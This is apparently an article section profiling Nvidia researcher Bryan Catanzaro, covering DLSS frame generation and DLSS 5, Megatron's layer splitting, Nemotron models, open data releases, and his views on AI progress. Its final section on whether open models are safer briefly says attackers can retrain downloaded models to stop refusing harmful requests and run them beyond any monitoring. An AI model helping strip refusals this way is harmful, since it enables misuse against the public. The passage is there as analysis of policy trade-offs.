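Reviewers dispute whether a generated frame is equal to a rendered one. A game that renders 60 frames a second produces a new one every 16.7 milliseconds. With three generated frames in each gap, the screen shows 240 frames a second, one every 4.2 milliseconds. The motion looks smoother, but as Digital Trends explained, the game still takes 16.7 milliseconds to render the next frame, so it responds to the player no faster. Frame generation also adds some delay, because DLSS needs the later rendered frame before it can create the frames in between.

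Nvidia responds that DLSS as a whole reduces delay, and reports that in the game *Avowed*, DLSS 4 raised the frame rate from 35 to 215 per second and cut the delay from 114 to 43 milliseconds. The generated frames can't have shortened the delay. If three in four of the 215 frames were generated, the game was rendering about 54 a second instead of 35, because upscaling gave it less to draw. Nvidia's Reflex software, which stops frames from queuing up for the GPU, probably helped too. Measuring the delay that frame generation adds would require turning only that setting on and off while upscaling and Reflex stay on.

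Nvidia has also developed Frame Warp, which shifts a finished frame just before it reaches the screen to match the player's latest movement. In *The Finals*, a shooting game, Reflex cut the delay from 56 to 27 milliseconds, and Frame Warp cut it to 14. But Nvidia presents Frame Warp as an alternative for competitive players who care most about delay, so those numbers aren't evidence against the complaint about generated frames.

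The other complaint is about image errors. Motion vectors describe solid objects well, but they are often wrong for reflections and on-screen text, such as a name floating above a character. Nvidia's own report shows that these elements stutter badly if frame generation relies on the vectors alone, so frame generation also uses a neural network to correct them. TechSpot's review of DLSS 4 advised against frame generation when the game renders only 30 frames a second, because objects move further between rendered frames and each mistake stays on the screen longer. The review also warned that slowed-down video makes the errors look worse than they do in play.

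Catanzaro responds to image errors by continuing to train the model. At the CES trade show in January 2025, he said that a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs had been working on DLSS nonstop for six years, PC Gamer (2025) reported. According to TechSpot, much of this work involves studying failures, such as the ghostly trails that moving objects can leave behind, and then retraining the model. This is reasonable, because such errors have become less common with each version. More training can't reduce the delay, though, which comes from waiting for the next rendered frame.

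Some critics call the generated images "fake frames". Burke, Lathan and Thang (2025), of the hardware review site Gamers Nexus, found them very difficult to measure accurately and objected to the way Nvidia presented them in benchmarks. In a 2023 discussion covered by PC Gamer's *Nvidia calls time on native-res gaming*, Catanzaro had rejected the idea that AI rendering is less real. He argued that traditional game graphics are full of tricks that imitate light. Path tracing simulates how light actually travels, but it is so slow that games can only use it in real time if AI fills in most of the picture. He has a point about lighting, but it doesn't settle the argument over whether 240 frames a second in a benchmark means the same thing when the game has rendered only 60 of them.

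### DLSS 5

Nvidia released the current version, DLSS 5, on September 3, 2026 with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*. Unlike earlier versions, it changes the lighting and materials in a finished frame to make them more realistic. Light shines through players' ears, for example, and shadows are deeper where a jersey touches the skin. Studios can adjust the strength of the effect and exclude parts of the image. Upscaling and frame generation are still available alongside it.

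Earlier versions of DLSS reduced the GPU's work, but DLSS 5 adds a lot. In TechSpot's tests without frame generation, the frame rate on an RTX 5090 at 4K fell from 192 to 76 frames per second. On an RTX 5080, it fell from 185 to 53. Lowering the game settings barely helped, because the network processes the full-sized image after upscaling, which takes the same time regardless of the settings. Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* called the visual gains "almost too subtle for most gamers".

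In October Nvidia released a smaller model that it said took half the time to run, according to TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?*. On the RTX 5090, DLSS 5 originally added about 7.9 milliseconds to a frame that took 5.2. Halving the 7.9 would give about 109 frames a second, still far below the 192 without DLSS 5. Catanzaro's claim about efficiency therefore applies to upscaling and frame generation, but not to everything now called DLSS.

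### Why Nvidia built Megatron

Megatron started as a demonstration, meant to train the largest possible language models on many GPUs and show that Nvidia's systems were good at it. Catanzaro says that after Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, some companies asserted that large transformers could only be made without Nvidia's hardware. He recalls reading this in official blog posts, which he thinks the companies later removed. He didn't name the companies, so the story is hard to check. Catanzaro also chose the project's name by asking himself what the biggest and baddest transformer was. His answer was Megatron, the chief villain in the Transformers toys and cartoons.

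A transformer language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words. Larger models were proving more accurate, but GPU memory limited their size. During training, a GPU has to store each weight, its gradient and some running averages that the training method uses, which typically took about 16 bytes per weight with the methods of the time. A model with 8.3 billion weights would therefore need about 133 gigabytes, but the V100 GPUs that Nvidia used had only 32 gigabytes each. Copying the whole model to every GPU, as in Deep Speech 2, would not have helped.

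One solution is to put different layers on different GPUs. But a GPU with later layers must wait for the earlier layers to finish, and keeping all the GPUs busy takes complicated scheduling. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) instead splits each layer across the GPUs, so that they all work on the same layer at once.

### Splitting a layer

Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

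output = f(XA) · B

The real function is called GeLU. It's close to replacing negative numbers with zero, which is easier to follow in an example. Take

X = [1, 2], A = [[3, −4], [−1, 3]], B = [[5], [10]]

On one GPU, XA is [1·3 + 2·(−1), 1·(−4) + 2·3] = [1, 2]. Neither number is negative, so f changes nothing, and the output is 1·5 + 2·10 = 25.

To use two GPUs, Megatron gives each one a column of A and the matching row of B. The first GPU has the column (3, −1) and the weight 5. It computes 1, applies f, and multiplies by the weight to get 1·5 = 5. The second has (−4, 3) and the weight 10, and gets 2·10 = 20. The GPUs then add their results to get the right answer, 5 + 20 = 25. Each GPU stores only half of the weights, and they communicate once, at the end.

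Splitting A by rows would have been worse because the GPUs would need an extra exchange in the middle of the calculation. The first GPU would get 1·[3, −4] = [3, −4] and the second 2·[−1, 3] = [−2, 6]. They would have to add these results to get [1, 2] before applying f. If each applied f first, they would have [3, 0] and [0, 6], and the final output would be an incorrect 75.

The other part of the layer, attention, combines information from different words in the text. It consists of separate units called heads, which Megatron divides among the GPUs. Each layer needs two exchanges between GPUs when the model makes a prediction and two more when training works backwards to find the gradients. The largest model had 72 layers, so each training step took at least 288 exchanges. These have to be fast, so Shoeybi and colleagues kept each copy of the model on eight GPUs inside one server, where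 connections were three times as fast as those between servers. They trained 64 copies on different text, using 512 GPUs in total.

This took only a few additions to an existing PyTorch program and no new compiler. Copperhead had to support many kinds of program, but Megatron handled one very important kind, which the team split by hand.

### What the 2019 paper found

The largest model had 8.3 billion parameters, and Shoeybi and colleagues believed it was the biggest transformer of its kind yet trained. The 512 GPUs sustained 15.1 quadrillion operations per second. A single GPU training a model of 1.2 billion parameters sustained 39 trillion, which was 30% of its theoretical peak and respectable for a full training run. Perfect scaling to 512 GPUs would have given about 20 quadrillion, so the scaling efficiency was 76% (a more detailed section of the paper puts it at 74%). Splitting the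 model and copying it 64 times therefore wasted about a quarter of the available speed. The 512 GPUs performed about 390 times as many operations per second as one GPU, but they did not finish the same job 390 times sooner, because the model grew along with the number of GPUs.

The larger models were also better. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 45.2% with 355 million parameters to 61.7% with 2.5 billion and 66.5% with 8.3 billion, beating the previous record of 63.2%. Earlier researchers had found that BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, got worse when they made it much bigger. Shoeybi and colleagues fixed this by changing the order of two steps in each layer, and their BERT models then kept improving up to 3.9 billion parameters. These gains mattered because a system for training huge models is little use if they don't work better,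 a problem the Stanford team had run into in 2013.

The paper has six authors: Mohammad Shoeybi, Mostofa Patwary, Raul Puri, Patrick LeGresley, Jared Casper and Catanzaro. The first three contributed equally, and Catanzaro is listed last, as the head of a laboratory usually is. Five of the six had worked at Baidu. Casper and LeGresley co-wrote *Deep Speech 2*, Shoeybi had worked on Baidu's speech synthesis system Deep Voice, and Patwary had worked on a 2017 study of how error rates fall as training data grows. Catanzaro's time at Baidu thus gave him both experience and colleagues who already knew how to train one model on many GPUs.

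### From demonstration to standard tool

Microsoft soon used Megatron to train Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters. That was about the limit of the 2019 design, because a model with more than 16 billion parameters would not fit in one server's 16 GPUs. Nvidia later combined the method with the layer-by-layer approach, and Catanzaro co-wrote a company post about scaling to a trillion parameters.

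Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nvidia got a lot of complaints from people who found the software hard to use, and he admits that ease of use was not part of the original goal. Nvidia assigned more engineers to it and created Megatron Core, a subset of the code with stricter rules for changes. About four teams now share the work. At times some of them wanted to develop their own versions, and the company had to bring the code back together.

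Catanzaro still considers Megatron much less user-friendly than the libraries of Hugging Face, a company known for open-source AI tools. He says Nvidia will always put hardware speed first, but he argues inside the company that developers' speed matters too, because people who give up on the software never get the hardware speed they paid for. Copperhead was based on much the same argument.

Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, said that Megatron used to have a bad reputation but that founders of new language model companies now tell each other to "just use Megatron". This is only one well-connected researcher's impression. Nvidia trains its own Nemotron models with Megatron. In January 2026 it was training the two larger Nemotron 3 models with 4-bit numbers, which its latest GPUs process very quickly. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding errors can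 easily spoil the training. Much of the work to prevent this goes into Megatron and a companion library, Transformer Engine.

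## Nemotron, his present role and his views on AI

As of December 2026, Catanzaro is still vice president of Applied Deep Learning Research, and he leads Nemotron with two other vice presidents, Jonathan Cohen and Kari Briski. Cohen heads applied research, according to a podcast in which he and Catanzaro discussed the project (Nvidia, 2025). Catanzaro told Interconnects in January 2026 that the three had each come to language models independently.

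Nvidia released its first Nemotron model in November 2023 and one with 340 billion parameters in June 2024. It made some later ones by further training Llama, Meta's open model. The models drew much more attention from 2025, after Nvidia combined several competing efforts.

### Joining the separate teams

Catanzaro thinks Nvidia took too long to combine its separate AI efforts. One group had a model and another had a dataset, and the two barely acknowledged each other in their papers. Each effort also needed its own GPUs.

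For a while Catanzaro wanted to stop people publishing AI papers unless the work was clearly part of Nemotron. He never imposed the rule, because he decided it would only cause resentment among researchers who could easily find other jobs. He chose "invitation and not control" instead. He, Cohen and Briski agreed to combine their work, and they kept telling their teams that Nemotron would be better if they worked together.

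They also made the project easier to join. It has about 20 areas, each with a "pilot in command" responsible for its technical decisions. Catanzaro says a plane may have several pilots, but only one should land it. People submit ideas on an internal website, and the pilot works out which experiments would prove or disprove them. The groups hold open meetings, so people from other teams can see what the groups need.

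Researchers usually test an idea with an ablation, which isolates the contribution of one component. Catanzaro's teams also run what he calls integration studies, which combine as many as a hundred ideas and compare the resulting model with the previous one. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test, and one change raises the score to 72 and another to 71, but the two interfere and together give 69. Ablations would show both as improvements. An integration study would reveal the drop but not which ideas caused it, so the teams still need ablations.

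The arrangement is more structured than the word "invitation" suggests. Three vice presidents set the direction, and one person makes the decisions in each area. Teams that work together and get more done receive more resources, according to ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, which is based on an interview with Catanzaro. It is hard to know how much the new structure improved the models, because Nvidia was putting more money and people into Nemotron at the same time.

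In January 2026 Catanzaro estimated that about 500 people were working on Nemotron nearly full-time. Nvidia had invited about 2,000 to the project's all-hands meeting that week, including people who mainly wanted to help others adopt the models. He put the real size of the effort between the two.

His own part in a given model is mostly leadership, as one of the project's papers, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Mixing different kinds of task slows the training down because some answers take much longer to check than others, so Wang and colleagues trained models on different kinds of task in stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* credits ten of its 12 authors as equal technical contributors, including Wei Ping, who led the work. The other two are Catanzaro and Mohammad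 Shoeybi, the first author of the Megatron paper. Nvidia lists *Nemotron-Cascade* in its Sydney programme for NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI research conferences.

### How Nemotron 3 Nano works

Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion, or a tenth, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Catanzaro wants this because, in his words, "the fastest model is the smartest model". A faster model can learn from more data in the same amount of time. Once people are using it, it can also do more reasoning on a hard problem at the same cost.

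Most of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights in a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs in a weighted sum. If the router gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and they produce [10, 0] and [0, 5], the result is 0.6·[10, 0] + 0.4·[0, 5] = [6, 2].

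Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Nano therefore needs roughly 6.4 billion operations per token instead of 63 billion. When a GPU generates a single reply, it must also read the active weights from memory for every token. At two bytes per weight, that is about 6.4 gigabytes instead of 63.

All 31.6 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts. When a GPU serves many people at once, their tokens together use most of the experts, so the GPU has to read most of the weights anyway, although it still does much less arithmetic.

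Nano is also built for inputs of up to a million tokens. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so an input a thousand times as long needs about a million times as many comparisons. Most of Nano's sequence-processing layers instead use Mamba, which processes the text once and keeps a running memory of fixed size, so its work grows only a thousandfold.

However, a fixed-size memory loses details. Suppose the memory is a single number, which halves at each step before the new input is added. The inputs 8, 4, 2 leave it at 8, then 4 + 4 = 8, then 4 + 2 = 6. But the inputs 0, 0, 6 also leave it at 6, so the two sequences can't be told apart from the memory. A real Mamba layer stores many numbers and learns what to keep, but it can still lose an exact fact from much earlier. Nvidia therefore includes a few attention layers, which can retrieve that fact. ByteByteGo reports that Nvidia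 published this hybrid result in 2024 and that the teams behind the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi have since moved toward hybrid designs too.

### Newer models and their users

The larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, followed in 2026. Nvidia's *Sparse Attention Still Has a Dense Problem* lists Super at 120 billion parameters and Ultra at 550 billion. Like Nano, both use a tenth of their parameters per token.

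The Nemotron 3.5 generation came next. Dotson (2026) reported on the expansion in October in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. Agentic systems, or agents, are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps. One of the 3.5 models, Bolt, accepts images as well as text. Unsloth converted Bolt for people to run on their own machines, and the name of that copy, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, indicates that the model has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active.

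On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick choices for agents, and a new generation, Nemotron 4. The first Nemotron 4 model, Super, is due in early 2027. Nvidia says a new architecture will let it generate tokens five times faster, but outside developers can't check this until the release. Nvidia set up the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partner organisations, so that others could shape the models before they were finished. Its members are contributing data and expertise.

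ByteByteGo puts total downloads of the Nemotron family at more than 100 million, though download counts can include repeated and automated downloads. Nvidia's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) reports that 145 papers cited Nemotron at that year's ICML, the conference where people had asked Catanzaro in 2008 why he had come. Nvidia calls Nemotron the "foundation" of this research, which is probably too strong, since researchers also cite models they used only for comparison.

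### Releasing the training data

Catanzaro wishes more people understood that Nemotron is "not just a model". Nvidia also publishes training methods, practice environments for reinforcement learning, and data. Nvidia counts more than 250 open datasets across all its AI work. Someone with only a model's weights can run or adapt it. With the data, they can also check whether test questions got into the training material, or change the data mixture and train a new model.

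Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. He told Catanzaro that Nvidia is one of the few groups his team looks to when it revises the later stages of its training. This is better evidence than a download count that the data is useful, because Lambert's team builds competing models and knows the alternatives.

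In 2025 Nvidia also began releasing pretraining data, the huge collections of text that a model learns from first. Few companies do this, and Lambert said it carries legal risk. Much of the text on the web belongs to other people, who can search a published dataset for their own work. Distributing copies also raises legal questions beyond those about training.

Catanzaro agreed that openness takes courage. He said Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" about some of these investments until more people there understood the benefits, and that he had argued for openness for some time. He didn't discuss copyright. Nvidia has moved from its own licences to OpenMDW, a Linux Foundation licence for open AI that makes users' rights clearer. But Nvidia can't license rights that belong to a web page's author. It also publishes synthetic "personas", realistic descriptions of people who don't exist, which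 help with privacy but don't resolve who owns the rest of the text.

### Why Nvidia gives the models away

Catanzaro calls Nvidia's support for open AI a business decision and gives two reasons. He told Interconnects that it would feel good to say the company does it out of charity, but "that's not the case".

One is chip design. Nvidia has to choose which calculations its future GPUs will make fast, and that depends on how people will build AI. The 4-bit hardware in its Blackwell GPUs is useful for training only if models can learn with such low-precision numbers, so Nvidia trained its own models to find out. Hardware features can also go underused. Nvidia's GPUs since the Ampere generation have supported sparsity, which speeds up a network by skipping some of its weights, but Catanzaro doesn't think people use it enough. Nvidia can't simply ask customers what they need, because they find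 out through expensive experiments that they keep secret.

The other reason is that Nvidia sells more when more people build AI. Catanzaro says Nvidia works with more companies than any other big AI firm, from small start-ups to the largest cloud providers, so growth almost anywhere is an opportunity for it.

Chip design explains why Nvidia trains models but not why it releases them, since it could learn a lot from private ones. ByteByteGo argues that a company can easily fool itself about a model nobody else uses. That's a fair point, but Nvidia's wish for a bigger market explains the releases much better.

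Critics can reasonably object that companies most favor openness in products they don't sell. Free models make GPUs more useful and put pressure on companies that charge for closed models. Meanwhile, Nvidia keeps tight control of CUDA, which ties developers to its chips. Lambert made a friendlier version of this point, saying that Nvidia benefits if research happens on its GPUs rather than AMD's. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomes competition but is "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers. He gave his own start with CUDA as an example of what such outreach can do.

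People can use the models whatever Nvidia's motive is, so its self-interest matters mainly if it changes. Lambert noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued well for open models and then changed his mind. Nvidia's commitment looks more secure because its income comes from systems rather than models. It could weaken if the laboratories that sell closed models became such important customers that Nvidia no longer wanted to compete with them.

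A company can also support open models without giving up much. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter backing them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly offer closed models. Anthropic had not signed. Catanzaro doesn't want open models to replace closed ones. He calls the leading closed systems extraordinary and thinks they are already doing well, while open development needs more help. Huang holds a similar view. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Briski quotes him telling an audience, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing."

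### Infrastructure or a single event

Catanzaro sees AI as infrastructure, like the internet. He thinks shops and hospitals could work out their own, very different uses for the internet because it was built on open technology. He compares intelligence to potential energy, which does nothing until released, because a model has little effect until people apply it to a problem. He says every organisation knows things about its customers and data that nobody else knows, so it is in the best position to apply AI to its own work. Open models help because the organisation can change them.

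He doesn't believe in the singularity, which he describes as the idea that once somebody declares human-level AI, the world changes forever and everyone loses their jobs. In his view, intelligence has too many forms for any single test to capture. He jokes that Nvidia wouldn't choose its next chief executive by SAT score. He says a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't put him out of work, because he doesn't spend his days solving maths problems.

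Nvidia has since reached that standard with its own open models. Nvidia's *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026) reports gold-level scores for fine-tuned Nemotron models at both the mathematical olympiad and its programming equivalent. Catanzaro still has his job, as he expected, but this is only weak evidence for his view. People who expect sudden change need AI to become good at the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, but they don't need intelligence to be one single thing. Each generation of AI could then help build the next one faster. Catanzaro's argument about speed contains part of this loop, because he expects faster models to become more capable.

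Catanzaro also gave the best reply to this when he told Interconnects that computing power remains one of the fundamental limits on AI, and an automated researcher would still have to wait for its experiments to run. As in his first GPU program, the part that doesn't get faster limits the overall speedup. If AI made 90% of research almost instant and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go about ten times faster. But that would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which most people would experience as sudden. So bottlenecks are a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but they don't show that change will be gradual.

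He later told ByteByteGo that the real bottleneck was the variety of environments in which models practise, not data or compute. This supports his view if people have to build those environments one industry at a time, but much less so if AI can build them too.

His point about organisations is strongest for jobs, because companies take time to change how they work even when the technology is ready. The point is less reassuring about misuse, because a small group with a dangerous system doesn't have to wait for hospitals and shops to adopt it.

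Dario Amodei, Catanzaro's former colleague at Baidu, has argued for slowing development of the most capable models. The case for this is much stronger if AI's abilities can jump, because developers would need time to test a system before its mistakes became serious. If AI spreads as the internet did, people can fix many problems along the way, and a delay mostly postpones the benefits. Even then, some mistakes might be irreversible, so someone could accept Catanzaro's view of AI as infrastructure and still favor slowing down.

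### Whether open models are safer

ByteByteGo lists safety as a side benefit of Nvidia's approach. It argues that people usually catch more flaws in a technology when anyone can examine it, citing the internet as an example. The article doesn't attribute this argument to Catanzaro, but Nvidia has taken a similar position. In July 2026, Nvidia and other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to give defenders more visibility and control, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Nvidia contributed NOOA, a free framework for testing AI agents and tracing what they do.

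Researchers can study open models without asking the developer, and they can use Nemotron's published data to look for the source of a fault. A bank can also use an open model to check its systems for weaknesses without sending confidential code to another company.

The comparison with ordinary software is limited, however, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code to find a faulty line and publish a correction. Attackers who have downloaded a model can keep the old version after the developer improves it, and they can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If they run it on their own machines, no company can monitor their requests or close their accounts.

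Supporters of open models can answer that a new release should be judged by how much it adds to what is already available. Attackers already have other open models and can sometimes misuse closed ones, so holding back a model of ordinary ability may hurt defenders more than attackers. This is a good argument for releasing a model like Nano, but a poor one for releasing the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because attackers would gain something they couldn't get elsewhere and the developer couldn't take it back.
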